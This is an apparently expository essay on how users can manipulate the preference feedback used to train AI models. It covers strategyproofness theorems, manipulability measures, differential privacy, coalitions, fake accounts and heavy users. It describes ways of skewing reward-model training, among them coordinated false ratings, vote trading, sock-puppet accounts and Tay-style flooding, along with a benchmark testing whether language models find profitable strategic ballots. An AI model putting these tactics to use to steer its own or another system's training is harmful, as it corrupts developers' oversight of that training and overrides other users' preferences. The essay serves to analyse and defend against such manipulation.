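The theorem applies only when there are at least three possible outcomes, so a developer could avoid it by asking users only whether to keep the current version or switch to a new one. That works for a single decision, but the incentive can return if the developer holds a series of these votes, testing each new version against the last winner. Suppose the three colleagues first choose between formal and friendly, and then between the winner and terse. If everyone votes honestly, formal beats friendly but then loses to terse, the lawyer's last choice. If she instead votes for friendly in the first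 round, friendly wins both votes.

A reward model ranks all the answers instead of naming one winner, but many ranking rules face a limit similar to the theorem's. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) shows that a rule that treats all voters alike and respects their unanimous preferences can't be strategyproof when there are at least five alternatives and an even number of voters. With four alternatives, the result holds when the number of voters is a multiple of four.

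Strategyproofness also requires honesty to be best whatever the other voters report. Real users rarely know what others have reported, so a developer might settle for a rule under which honesty is best given what users can reasonably guess. McLennan (2007), in *Manipulation in Elections with Uncertain Preferences*, studies this weaker requirement in large elections, where a voter thinks of the others as random draws from a population. He finds that even then, a rule with at least three alternatives has to be a random dictatorship if it treats voters alike and never picks an option that everyone ranks below another. His model requires honesty to be best for every such population, though, while a developer who knows roughly what users want needs it to be best only for populations like theirs. But keeping reports secret won't by itself stop users who gain by exaggerating whatever the others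 report.

Voters in the theorem neither pay nor receive money. If a developer could charge each user for the loss their report causes to others, exaggerating could cost users money. But the developer would have to bill customers for their ratings, and customers would have to be able to put a price on how the assistant behaves towards them. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that payments are often impractical.

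A voter also loses nothing by casting a false ballot. The same is true of a user who gives a false thumbs-down, but less so of a programmer who rejects a good code suggestion to influence the model, because she then has to write the code herself. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if people care enough about the direct results of their own demonstrations, honesty is their best choice under any rule. They suggest that Tay would have avoided its problem by reading people's work accounts, where sending offensive messages would have hurt the senders themselves.

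### Worst cases and typical users

A developer might reply that few groups of users resemble the ones in these proofs. The theorem guarantees only that, for at least one combination of preferences, at least one person can gain by misreporting. It doesn't establish how often this happens or how much that person gains, so a rule can count as open to manipulation even if misreporting rarely helps anyone, and then only slightly.

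The 1/k limit also depends on what people happen to want. The bad case can arise without anyone arranging it, but it won't always arise. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a set of weights to each participant's real choices about kidney allocation, food distribution, trolley problems and language model answers. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare in all four datasets. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on what was better and differed in how much they cared. In the trolley and language model data, they also disagreed about what was better, but not in the extreme pattern that the proof requires.

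This is good evidence that the worst case is unusual, though it comes from two-way choices and a simplified picture of people's preferences. For the language model answers, the researchers reduced the preferences of 2,387 annotators to 15 features. Random dictatorship, pooled RLHF and a rule that maximised total welfare each still left some of those annotators worse off than random choices would have.

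In the worst-case proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues, every extra labeler makes the guarantee worse. They also study a median-based method in a more typical case, where labelers are drawn from a common population and the assistant can adjust each feature independently. There, more labelers help. With k labelers, d features and enough data from each person, the share of welfare lost shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/k), so the result gets closer to the best possible as k grows. The method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to estimate people's weights from a limited number of comparisons.

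### An apparent exception

One recent result seems to contradict the theorem. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models an assistant that repeatedly trains on its own selected outputs. In each round the company, called the "Owner", chooses which outputs the assistant should learn from. The "Public" then chooses which of the newly trained assistant's outputs to share and keep, and these go into the next round's data. The paper proves that neither side can improve its long-run result by misreporting its preferences, whatever the other reports. The setup has many possible outcomes, no payments and no penalty for lying.

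It lacks a rule without a dictator. Another theorem in the same paper shows that when the two sides have no favourite outputs in common, only the Owner's favourites survive in the long run, and the Public's preferences decide which of those remain. If the Owner has a single favourite, the Public has no influence. If the two sides share some favourites, those survive, which is also what would happen if the Owner chose first and the Public broke ties.

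Gibbard described this arrangement in 1977 as a serial dictatorship, with a dictator who always gets a first choice and a "prime henchman" who breaks the dictator's ties. He noted that neither can gain by lying. The arrangement is dictatorial in the original theorem's sense, so Falahati and colleagues have not found an exception to the theorem.

Their model also treats the Public as a single player with one set of preferences, so it doesn't address whether one user could gain at other users' expense by misleading the system. Their experiments tracked how the outputs changed over repeated rounds when both sides acted on their real preferences, and didn't test what happens when someone lies.

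## Measures of how manipulable a system is

Assessing how manipulable a rule is requires separate measures of how much a liar gains, how often the chance to gain by lying arises, how much the lie harms other users, and how many people it takes. A rule can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

The ten people in the earlier example want answer lengths of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose a coalition of c people who all want 9 joins them. The coalition does best by reporting 10 if the developer uses the mean, but its members can do no better than report their true preference of 9 if the developer uses the median.

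| Coalition size c | Mean, coalition honest | Mean, coalition reports 10 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6 |
| 9 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 7 |
| 11 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 9 |

Under the mean, lying moves the setting by between a tenth of a point and half a point. Under the median, lying has no effect, but once the coalition has eleven members, it gets exactly the setting it wants. The median would stay at 9 even if the other ten users all reported 0, whereas each of them could shift a capped mean slightly.

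### The largest gain from one lie

In the notation used earlier, where g is the aggregation rule, h a user's honest report and u that user's true utility, the most the user can gain by lying is

gain = max over r of u(g(r, others' reports)) − u(g(h, others' reports)).

Researchers who train neural networks to run auctions call this quantity regret. A rule is ε-strategyproof if regret is at most ε for every user, every set of true preferences and every set of reports from the others, and it is strategyproof if ε = 0.

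Suppose a person's utility falls by one unit for each point between the setting and their target. If the setting is the mean of n reports on a scale of 0 to 10, the most a person can gain by misreporting is 10(n − 1)/n², or 0.83 with eleven people. The woman who wants 9 gains only 0.09. The largest gain goes to someone who wants 0.91 when the other ten all report 0. An honest report would produce a setting of 0.08, while a report of 10 produces the 0.91 they want.

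Even honest answers to comparisons vary. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore define the gain from lying as a difference between average results, so that a user who corrects her own mistakes is not counted as lying.

An auditor can use algebra to find the best lie for a simple formula such as the mean, but has to search for it in a trained system by trying false reports. A search that misses the best lie makes the system look safer than it is. An and Du describe this problem in auctions run by neural networks. The training procedure searches for profitable false bids by making small improvements to a starting guess, and it can get stuck on a mediocre lie. During training, some of these auctions seemed to give bidders almost no incentive to lie, but stronger searches later found profitable lies. Starting from many different guesses helps, but a measured ε remains a lower limit unless somebody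 proves that no better lie exists. Researchers have proved this only in restricted settings.

Even an exact ε measures only the liar's gain, not the losses to everyone else. In the earlier example with eleven labelers, the liar gained 0.01 and the other ten lost a total of 9.999.

### The welfare lost

To include the other users, one can compare the total utility W under honest reports with the total under the reports people actually send:

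loss from lying = W(honest reports) − W(actual reports).

Kleine Buening and colleagues measure something broader, which they call suboptimality. They take the best welfare that any behaviour of the assistant could achieve and subtract what it actually achieves. This adds two losses together:

suboptimality = [W(best) − W(honest reports)] + [W(honest reports) − W(actual reports)].

The first bracket comes from the rule itself, and the second comes from lying. Under a dictatorship the second bracket is zero but the first can be large, so a developer who looks only at the sum can't tell whether to change the rule or discourage lying.

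With five people in the coalition, the mean of honest reports is 6.0, which is also the best setting for the whole group of fifteen. If all five report 10, they gain a total of 1.67 units and the other ten lose 2.67, so the loss from lying is 1. The loss can also be negative. When the eleven people in the original example each exaggerated as far as it helped them, nearly all of them lied, but the mean moved from 4.91 to 5.0 and their total distance from what they wanted fell from 17.09 to 17.

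Calculating this loss requires a prediction of which lies people will tell, as well as true utilities on a common scale, which developers don't have. Kleine Buening and colleagues also use a ratio, achieved welfare divided by the best possible welfare, but it depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. If every user's utility rises by 100 for reasons unrelated to the assistant, the ratio moves close to 1 and the harm from a lie looks trivial.

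### Influence, breakdown and forcing coalitions

Three other measures leave out utility and quantify only how far reports can move the outcome, so they apply to vandals as well as strategic users.

The influence of one report is the largest change in the outcome that a single user can cause by switching from any report to any other:

influence = max |g(r, others' reports) − g(r′, others' reports)|.

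The breakdown point is the smallest share of reports that, if falsified, can move the outcome without limit. A forcing coalition for an outcome t is a group that can produce t whatever everyone else reports, and the measure is the size of the smallest such group. The table below compares the capped mean and the median for eleven users. Its breakdown row has to assume an unbounded scale.

| Measure | Mean | Median |
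|---|---|---|
| Largest gain from one lie | 0.83 | 0 |
| Influence of one report | 0.91 | 10 |
| Breakdown point, scale without ends | 1/11 | 6/11 |
| Smallest coalition that can force a setting of 10 | 11 | 6 |

The median's influence of 10 arises when five people report 0 and five report 10, because the eleventh person's report is then the median. If she wants 5, she can report 5 and get it, so her influence gives her no reason to lie. A vandal in the same position could move the setting from one end of the scale to the other. If influence is low, nobody can gain much by lying, but the gain can also be small when influence is high.

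The breakdown point can mislead in two ways. On a capped scale, the mean's well-known weakness disappears, because one extreme report can no longer move it arbitrarily far. The outcome can also move before the share of manipulators reaches the breakdown point, even when that point is high. Nine people who joined the original ten were just short of a majority, yet they moved the median from 4.5 to 7. Researchers who plant false feedback in training data report a more practical figure, the share of planted examples at which a model's behaviour changes.

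A forcing coalition has to succeed whatever other people report, while a real coalition only has to succeed against the reports they actually make. Whether the mean or the median is easier for a real coalition to manipulate depends on how far the group wants to move the result. Against the ten people in the example, it takes four people reporting 10 to raise the mean to 6, and five to raise the median that far. To reach 9, it takes 45 people under the mean and 11 under the median.

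### How often a lie pays

Suppose the lawyer, the publicist and the engineer who share a writing assistant agree on a rule: if two of them rank the same style first it wins, and otherwise the lawyer's favourite does. Each can rank the three styles in six ways, which makes 216 possible combinations, or profiles. In 36 of them, one in six, somebody gains by lying. That fraction is the share of manipulable profiles:

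share = (profiles in which some voter has a profitable lie) / (all profiles).

*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) uses a finer measure called manipulation power. A voter's manipulation power is the probability that replacing their ballot in a random profile with another random ballot gives them a better result. The publicist and the engineer each have a manipulation power of 1/27, and the lawyer has none. The measure resembles the Banzhaf index in voting theory, which measures how often a voter's ballot decides an election when everybody votes at random.

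With three alternatives and n voters, Friedgut and colleagues prove that

M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ ≥ C · D⁶,

where Mᵢ is the manipulation power of voter i and C is a constant. D is the rule's distance from the exceptions in the original theorem. To turn the rule into a dictatorship, or into one that picks only two of the alternatives, one would have to change its outcome in at least a share D of all profiles. The total doesn't fade away as voters join, although each voter's part of it can shrink in proportion to 1/n. C is extremely small. For rules that treat all alternatives alike, which voting theorists call neutral, the bound is D² times a constant of a more reasonable size.

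Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, covered neutral rules with four or more alternatives. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, then dropped the requirement that the rule be neutral. This matters for assistants, because a developer who forbids some answers whatever users want has a rule that isn't neutral. Mossel and Rácz give the similar example of a search engine in child-safe mode. They prove that the share of manipulable profiles with k alternatives is at least

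D¹⁵ / (10³⁹ · n⁶⁷ · k¹⁶⁶).

With ten voters, four alternatives and D = 0.1, this bound is about 1 in 10²²¹. Ten voters have only about 6 × 10¹³ profiles, so the original theorem, which guarantees at least one manipulable profile, gives a much stronger bound. The new bound becomes stronger only at about 230 voters. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds aren't tight and that they didn't try to optimise them. The new theorem is valuable because it shows that the manipulable share of profiles can't shrink exponentially with the number of voters, even though the number of profiles grows exponentially.

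For a particular rule, one can often work out the share of manipulable profiles directly. Under plurality voting, where the alternative with the most first places wins, Friedgut and colleagues note that a single voter among n can manipulate at most about 1/√n of the profiles, up to a constant factor. In a random election with 10,000 voters and three alternatives, the totals typically differ by dozens of votes, and one ballot matters in roughly one profile in a hundred. A coalition of around √n voters can often close such a gap. If the rule is instead to take the mean of the reported answer lengths, somebody can gain by lying in almost every profile, because almost everybody wants something other than the exact average. The mean therefore looks far worse than plurality by the share of manipulable profiles, but far better by the largest gain, since a lie gains very little when there are many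 users, whereas a successful lie under plurality changes the winner.

All these results assume that voters choose their rankings independently, with every ranking equally likely. Friedgut and colleagues point out that no such theorem could hold for every population, since a population could produce only profiles in which no voter gains by lying. Users of a real assistant agree about a great deal. If one answer has a steady lead in the population, the chance that a single ballot decides a plurality vote falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. Uniformly random voters produce unusually many close votes, so for plurality the assumption probably overstates how often a single voter could gain by lying.

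### Honesty in large groups

Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, allow for any population in place of the uniform one. They consider a user who knows what the population is like but not what the others have actually reported. A rule passes their test if, for every population in which each possible report has some chance of turning up, and for every ε above zero, there is a number of users beyond which

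expected utility from honesty ≥ expected utility from any lie − ε.

McLennan required honesty to be exactly the best choice for such voters, and only random dictatorship met that requirement. Azevedo and Budish let honesty fall short of the best choice by an amount that shrinks to zero as the group grows, which allows many more rules. An auction in which winners pay their own bids fails their test because bidders gain by bidding low however many rivals they have. An auction in which all winners pay the same market price passes because a single bidder in a large auction can hardly move that price.

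The test is less useful for choosing between rules that set one behaviour for everybody. A capped mean passes because one report moves it by at most 10/n. Plurality and Borda also pass, because one ballot among many independent ones almost never changes the winner. The test is better at detecting systems in which a user's report also decides something for that user alone, as a bid does in an auction.

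A vanishing gain from lying also keeps people honest only if lying takes some effort. With a million users, someone who wants 9 still does slightly better by reporting 10, and on a rating form 10 is as easy to enter as 9. If everyone reasons this way, the developer gets the same polarised reports as in the small group. The assumption that users report independently can also fail, for example when thousands read the same forum post urging them to mark down a new version.

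### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Computer scientists developed differential privacy to stop published statistics from revealing any one person's data. In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), McSherry and Talwar pointed out that the same property limits what anyone can gain by lying. If nobody can tell from the outcome what a person reported, that person's report can't have changed the outcome much.

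The definition applies to rules that use chance. Take any two sets of reports that differ in one person's report, and any utility function that is never negative. A rule is differentially private with parameter λ (most papers write ε) if

expected utility with one set ≤ e^λ × expected utility with the other.

Let H be what a user expects from honesty and L what she expects from a lie, with utilities between 0 and 1. The definition gives L ≤ e^λ · H, so H is at least e^(−λ) · L. The gain L − H is therefore at most (1 − e^(−λ)) · L, and since L is at most 1,

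gain ≤ 1 − e^(−λ).

For λ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.095. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) uses the simpler, looser bound of 2λ. The guarantee requires no payments or restrictions on what people want. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because the rule is only approximately strategyproof.

McSherry and Talwar's standard way to build such a rule is the exponential mechanism. It gives every possible outcome a score and picks an outcome at random, with a probability proportional to

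exp(λ × score / 2Δ),

where Δ is the most that one person's report can change any score. For the eleven people and their answer lengths, the score of a setting could be minus the total distance from all the reports, which makes Δ = 10. If the settings are the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and λ = 0.1, the best setting, 5, comes up about 10% of the time. A completely random choice would pick it 9% of the time, so the developer has bought honesty by almost ignoring the users. With 11,000 people who want the same lengths in the same proportions, the mechanism picks 5 more than 99% of the time, and the limit on each person's gain is still 0.095.

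If k people coordinate, each can gain at most 1 − e^(−kλ). With λ = 0.1, that limit is 0.63 for a group of ten and 0.95 for a group of thirty, close to the maximum of 1. To limit members of a group of 100 to 0.095, the limit for one person when λ = 0.1, the developer has to lower λ to 0.001, and then needs 1.1 million users to get an equally reliable choice. The same formula applies to one person with k accounts, or to one who sends k ratings if the developer has set λ per rating instead of per person.

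The limit also loosens when the developer reuses a person's reports. Pai and Roth note that two successive decisions that are each private with parameter λ are together private with parameter 2λ. A developer who retrains every five hours, as Cursor can, makes 144 versions in thirty days. If the same user's reports went into all of them with λ = 0.001 each time, the parameter for the month would be 0.144. The privacy guarantee weakens at a known rate, whereas a strategyproof rule may lose its guarantee completely over a series of decisions, as in the lawyer's two-round vote.

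Pai and Roth also describe a drawback that other researchers had raised. If a user's report hardly affects the outcome, she has almost no reason to lie but also almost no reason to tell the truth, so she may answer carelessly or follow a slight whim. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) addresses this with a lottery between two procedures. The rule nearly always uses the exponential mechanism, but very occasionally uses a second procedure that ignores social welfare and is designed only to get people to reveal what they want. In the paper's two applications, pricing and the siting of facilities, the rule falls short of the best result by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

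Another remedy is to hold people to what they report. In Pai and Roth's example, a seller uses a private mechanism to set a price, and everyone who claimed to value the product above that price has to buy it. Someone who overstates the product's value to her may have to pay more than it is worth to her. The exact counterpart for an assistant would be to give each user the answer length she asked for, which is possible only if the developer doesn't need a single setting for everyone.

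### How hard a profitable lie is to find

A user can exploit a lie that helps her only if she can find it. In 1989, as Friedgut and colleagues recount, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed defending voting rules by making such lies hard to find. They constructed a rule for which finding a false ballot that helps the voter is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it in reasonable time in every case as the number of alternatives grows. Bartholdi and Orlin later proved the same for single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest alternative in each round and passes its ballots to the voters' next choices.

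Friedgut and colleagues object that these are worst-case results. A rule can be NP-hard to manipulate because of a few intricate elections and still be easy to manipulate in most others. When there are few alternatives, a voter can try every ranking, since there are only 6 ways to rank three alternatives and 120 ways to rank five. Even with many alternatives, random attempts can work. Under the conditions Mossel and Rácz study, a random voter who shuffles four neighbouring alternatives in her ranking has a chance of success that falls only polynomially with the number of voters and alternatives. Where people teach by demonstration, Fickinger and colleagues' solver finds a close approximation to the best lie in polynomial time.

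Friedgut and colleagues don't consider a computational barrier to manipulation hopeless, though. The average-case theorems assume uniformly random votes, and they don't rule out that only a few voters in each election can find a lie that benefits them.

A user who can't work out a useful lie alone could ask a language model to do it. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for measuring how good models are at this. It contains 600 elections with five voters and three to five alternatives, under five voting rules. The model plays one voter. It receives that voter's true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the order for breaking ties, and returns a ballot. A program has already checked every possible ballot to find any that would give the voter a better result than voting sincerely. In exactly half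 of the elections there are none, so the benchmark can detect models that lie for no benefit. Four versions of the prompt tell the model to vote sincerely, to get the best result it can, to remember the value of honest voting, or to act as an expert in voting theory.

The main measure is the discovery rate, the share of manipulable elections in which the model's ballot gets it a better result than an honest ballot would. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report no discovery rates for language models and found no peer-reviewed study that measures them for this task. They give only reference rates, which are 0% for a voter who is always honest, 22% for one who picks a valid ballot at random, and 100% for one who checks every ballot.

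| Voting rule | Discovery rate of a random ballot |
|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 29.9% |
| Plurality | 26.9% |
| Copeland (most head-to-head wins) | 21.7% |
| Approval | 18.7% |
| Borda | 12.8% |

In these small elections, profitable lies are fairly common wherever any exist. The figure for approval voting depends on a convention. Voters under that rule mark every alternative they find acceptable, but the benchmark counts a ballot as sincere only if it approves the top half of the voter's ranking, rounded up. A voter who honestly finds only one of five alternatives acceptable would therefore count as strategic.

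The ranking of the rules by how easy they are to manipulate may also change when a voter has to learn how to lie. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically with limited information about the other ballots. Borda was comparatively easy for the networks to exploit and instant runoff comparatively hard, which is the opposite of their order in the table. Random guesses succeed fairly often under instant runoff, but a voter may have trouble predicting which ones will succeed because the order of eliminations depends on ballots the voter can't see.

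The benchmark removes that uncertainty by showing the model all the other ballots. There are at most 120 ballots to check, so a model that can write and run a short program can try them all and needs no insight into voting. A real assistant is harder to steer because a user can test a lie only by sending it and waiting for the next version, and one person's reports may change that version too little to notice.

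## Coalitions, fake accounts and heavy users

Users acting together can move an assistant further than any one of them could, and they can also gain from lies that would hurt any member who told them alone. Suppose the lawyer, the publicist and the engineer who share a writing assistant hold separate majority votes on two features. Only the lawyer wants legal warnings in every draft, and only the publicist wants emoji. Each feature is worth 5 to the user who wants it and -1 to each of the others. If everyone votes honestly, each feature loses by two votes to one. But if the lawyer and the publicist agree to vote for each other's feature, both features win.

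| | Honest votes, neither feature | Traded votes, both features |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 1 | 5 |
| Publicist | 1 | 5 |
| Engineer | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 10 |

Under separate majority votes, no single voter has a reason to lie. If the lawyer voted for emoji and got nothing in return, she would lose 1. The trade raises the total here, but if each woman valued her own feature at 1.5, they would still trade and the total would fall from 4 to 3. They also have to trust each other, because if the publicist keeps her promise, the lawyer does best by breaking hers, which gets her 6.

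A rule is group strategyproof if no coalition can misreport in a way that benefits all of its members. Write h_C for the honest reports of a coalition C and r_C for the reports it sends. There must then be no situation in which

uᵢ(g(r_C, others' reports)) > uᵢ(g(h_C, others' reports)) for every member i of C.

A coalition can have just one member, so every group strategyproof rule is also strategyproof. Berga, Moreno and Barberà explain in *Individual versus group strategy proofedness* that whether the reverse holds depends on which preferences people can have. It fails for the two features above but holds for single-scale preferences, such as those over answer length. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) credits the second result to Hervé Moulin. With the median, for example, people who want a longer answer than the median already report numbers above it, so they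 can't raise it by exaggerating. If they team up with people who want a shorter answer, any change in the median hurts one side.

This protection doesn't cover bribes, because the definition only rules out lies that benefit every member directly. In the earlier example with eleven people and a median of 5, four people want more than 5. If the setting rose to 6, they would gain 4 units in total, and the two people who want 5 would lose 1 unit each. The four could pay those two to report 6.

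It also does not extend to every question that involves a scale. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) shows that when users report a range of acceptable lengths and the rule returns a range, no efficient rule that treats users alike is group strategyproof. Apart from near-dictatorships, the only group strategyproof rules keep one end of the range fixed whatever users report.

A coalition also has to recognise when voting dishonestly would help it. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, consider coalitions that know which outcomes are possible under each combination of ballots they could cast, but nothing about how other people will vote. For example, eleven users might choose an answer style by plurality vote. Six of them like terse answers least, but three of the six prefer formal answers and three prefer friendly ones. If the six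 vote honestly, terse can win with five votes, against three each for formal and friendly. If all six vote for formal, it wins however the others vote, and all six prefer that to terse.

Arribillaga and colleagues call such a lie obvious. They prove that if a rule always elects an alternative that a majority of voters rank first, no coalition of fewer than half the voters has an obvious lie. If there are at least three alternatives and an odd number of voters, three or more, some coalition with a bare majority always has one. Smaller coalitions can still gain by lying, but to know when, they need some idea of how the others will vote.

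### The square-root threshold

A small coalition that can't predict the other votes can still change the result if the vote is close. Suppose n people choose independently between two answers with equal probability. The winner typically leads by around √n votes, which is 100 votes among 10,000 people and 1,000 among a million. If a coalition of k additional voters all back the same answer, it wins with a probability of about Φ(k/√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

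| k/√n | Coalition size, n = 10,000 | Coalition size, n = 1,000,000 | Chance that its answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 500 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 84% |
| 2 | 200 | 2,000 | 98% |
| 3 | 300 | 3,000 | 99.9% |

A coalition needs to be 3% of the size of the smaller group, but only 0.3% of the size of the larger one, to be almost sure of winning. When there are only two answers to choose from, its members don't have to lie.

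Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, prove a similar threshold for votes among more alternatives. Their result covers rules under which each ballot adds to a list of scores and only the order of the totals matters. They knew of no commonly studied rule outside this class, though other researchers later pointed out one, Dodgson's rule. If n people vote and n^p of them form a coalition, with p below 1/2, the chance that the coalition can manipulate a random set of votes is at most a constant times n^(p − 1/2). For 32 people among a million, n^(p − 1/2) is around 3%. If p is above 1/2, the coalition can almost certainly make any alternative win that the rule allows to win, and its chance of failure shrinks exponentially as n grows.

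When a coalition has around √n members, its power grows gradually with its size. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) shows that under many common rules, the chance that some coalition of B voters can gain by lying is proportional to B/√n until it levels off, so each extra member adds about as much as the one before. Electing the alternative that would have come last is much harder. With m alternatives, the chance under Borda and most similar rules is proportional to (B/√n)^(m − 1). For ten people among 10,000 and three alternatives, this factor is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for gaining by lying at all.

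The theorems don't give exact coalition sizes for a real system. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) proves that under any rule that treats voters alike and gives every alternative a real chance, a coalition of c√n voters can probably elect whichever alternative it likes, and gives a formula for c. With three equally strong alternatives, random rankings and a 95% chance of success, c is about 464. That is 464,000 people out of a million. For a group of 10,000, the formula gives 46,400, more than the whole group. A coalition of only about 1.6√n has the same chance in the simple two-answer calculation. The formula's figure is so much larger because it has to hold for every such rule, including some very strange ones.

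All of these results also require a fairly close contest between the answers. If 52% of users prefer one answer and 48% the other, the expected lead is 400 votes among 10,000 people and 40,000 among a million, so the coalition needed to overturn it grows in proportion to the number of users.

Mossel and colleagues call their assumption of independent votes restrictive, and it fits an assistant's users poorly because they read the same news and react to the same faulty update. Suppose a shared mood typically moves everyone's chance of preferring an answer by one percentage point in either direction. Among a million users, the lead then varies by about 20,000 votes instead of 1,000, and a coalition of 1,000 changes the winner about 2% of the time instead of 34%. Shared moods can therefore protect an assistant from small coalitions, but they can also produce a large, unorganised bloc that a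 developer can't easily tell from a conspiracy.

Xia also considers someone who can alter a fixed share of the votes, however small. In the worst case, the chance of a manipulable result no longer falls towards zero as the number of voters, n, grows, because even 0.1% of n eventually exceeds √n by any margin. So a developer can't rely on a growing user base for protection if the number of organised users grows in proportion.

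### Weight by volume

When comparisons are pooled, one user can have as much influence as a group voting together. Suppose 100 users supply 5,000 comparisons of the same two answers. One user supplies 500 and always picks the second answer. The other 99 supply about 45 each and pick the first answer 54% of the time.

| | Share for the first answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Every comparison counts equally | 2,430 of 5,000, or 48.6% | Second answer |
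| Every person counts equally | 53.5% | First answer |

The heavy user has 10% of the weight in the pool, instead of the 1% she would have if every person counted equally. She can overturn a majority of up to 55.6% among the other users, whereas with equal weights the limit would be 50.5%. She has even more influence on a topic if she concentrates on it. If all 500 of her comparisons are about cooking and the other users supply only 300 cooking comparisons, she provides 62.5% of the reward model's training data on cooking.

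The usual theory of pooled feedback leaves out heavy users. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025), for example, the developer draws an annotator at random for every comparison, so on average everyone contributes the same amount. That can be roughly true of paid labelers with assigned work, but people who rate answers whenever they like contribute unequally, as Tay's pranksters showed by sending so many messages.

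Heavy users may still deserve more weight. Someone who works with an assistant for eight hours a day is affected by its behaviour far more than someone who opens it once a month, and should count for more if the goal is to maximise the total benefit over all conversations. But developers should base that weight on how much people use the assistant, because the number of ratings they send is a poor measure of use.

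### Fake accounts

Giving every account equal weight stops people from gaining influence by submitting more comparisons, but it rewards them for opening more accounts. If the heavy user splits her 500 comparisons among ten accounts, the developer sees 109 users. She then holds 10/109 of the weight, or 9.2%, which is almost the share she had before accounts were weighted equally. She can also coordinate her accounts more reliably than the lawyer and the publicist can coordinate with each other, because either of them could break their deal.

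A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by using several identities. In *The Effect of False-Name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) proved that no false-name-proof online auction of several goods can always be efficient.

Rules that make honesty the best policy for one account can easily fail this test. Under random dictatorship, ten accounts give a person almost ten times the chance of being drawn. Under the median, the woman who wants answers of length 9 can get them by opening ten more accounts, although she could gain nothing by lying from a single account.

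False-name-proof voting rules exist, but they hardly use the votes. Let p(a, b) be the chance that answer A wins when a people vote for A and b people vote for B, with at least one vote on each side. If a supporter of A must not gain by adding a second vote, then

p(a + 1, b) ≤ p(a, b).

If a supporter of A must not lose by turning up to vote, then

p(a + 1, b) ≥ p(a, b).

The two sides must therefore be equal, so the number of votes for A or B makes no difference. A rule that treats both answers alike must then give each a 50% chance whenever the voters disagree, even if 999,999 people prefer A and one prefers B.

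Vincent Conitzer extended this to any number of alternatives in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008), again for rules that treat the alternatives alike and under which voting never leaves anyone worse off. Such a rule must either pick an alternative completely at random or draw two at random, adopt one if every voter prefers it to the other, and toss a coin if they disagree. It can also mix the two methods, but in a large and varied group nearly every decision would be random.

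A more useful rule is possible when the question is narrower, such as how long answers should be. If the developer always adopts the shortest length anyone requests, extra accounts can't help someone who wants longer answers, and someone who wants the shortest answers already gets them with one account. The rule is safe against fake accounts because a single person's request decides the length, which is 2 for the eleven people in the earlier example.

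Fake accounts are much easier to guard against when they cost something. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) studied choices between two alternatives in which each extra vote has a price. They found a false-name-proof rule that is almost certain to pick the majority's choice in a large population. So a developer doesn't need to make fake accounts impossible, as long as creating them costs more than a user gains from them.

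### Identity checks, caps and equal weight

A developer could make fake accounts more expensive by asking for a phone number, a payment card or a government document before counting someone's feedback. Phone numbers are cheap to buy in bulk, while documents are harder to fake but much more intrusive to ask for. Ratings are often attached to conversations, which may be about an illness or a legal problem, so linking them to verified names makes any leak worse. Some honest people would stop giving feedback, and people without the required documents couldn't give any.

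Cryptographic credentials could reduce the loss of privacy. An issuer would check each person once, and that person could then prove that an account was their only one without revealing their name. Somebody would still have to carry out the first check, and people could sell or rent their credentials. Even a perfect check would not stop a thousand real people from agreeing on what to report.

A cap on each account needs no documents. With a limit of 50 comparisons, the heavy user's share in the example falls from 10% to 1.1% if nobody else exceeds the limit. She can get around the cap by splitting her comparisons across ten accounts, so it only works if accounts are hard to get. The cap also discards 450 of her comparisons, which may be the most careful ones in the pool.

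Equal weight per person discards nothing, but it can make the results much noisier. If each of user i's mᵢ comparisons has a weight of 1/mᵢ, then N users supply about as much information as

N² / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/m_N)

equally weighted comparisons. In the example, 5,000 comparisons become worth about 4,590, which is a small loss. But suppose 90 of the 100 users had given five comparisons each and ten had given 455 each. The same 5,000 comparisons would then be worth only about 555, because most of the weight would rest on 450 judgments by occasional users. The formula treats all comparisons as separate evidence. If a heavy user's answers mostly repeat one person's taste, they told the developer less about the whole group in the first place, and the real loss is smaller.

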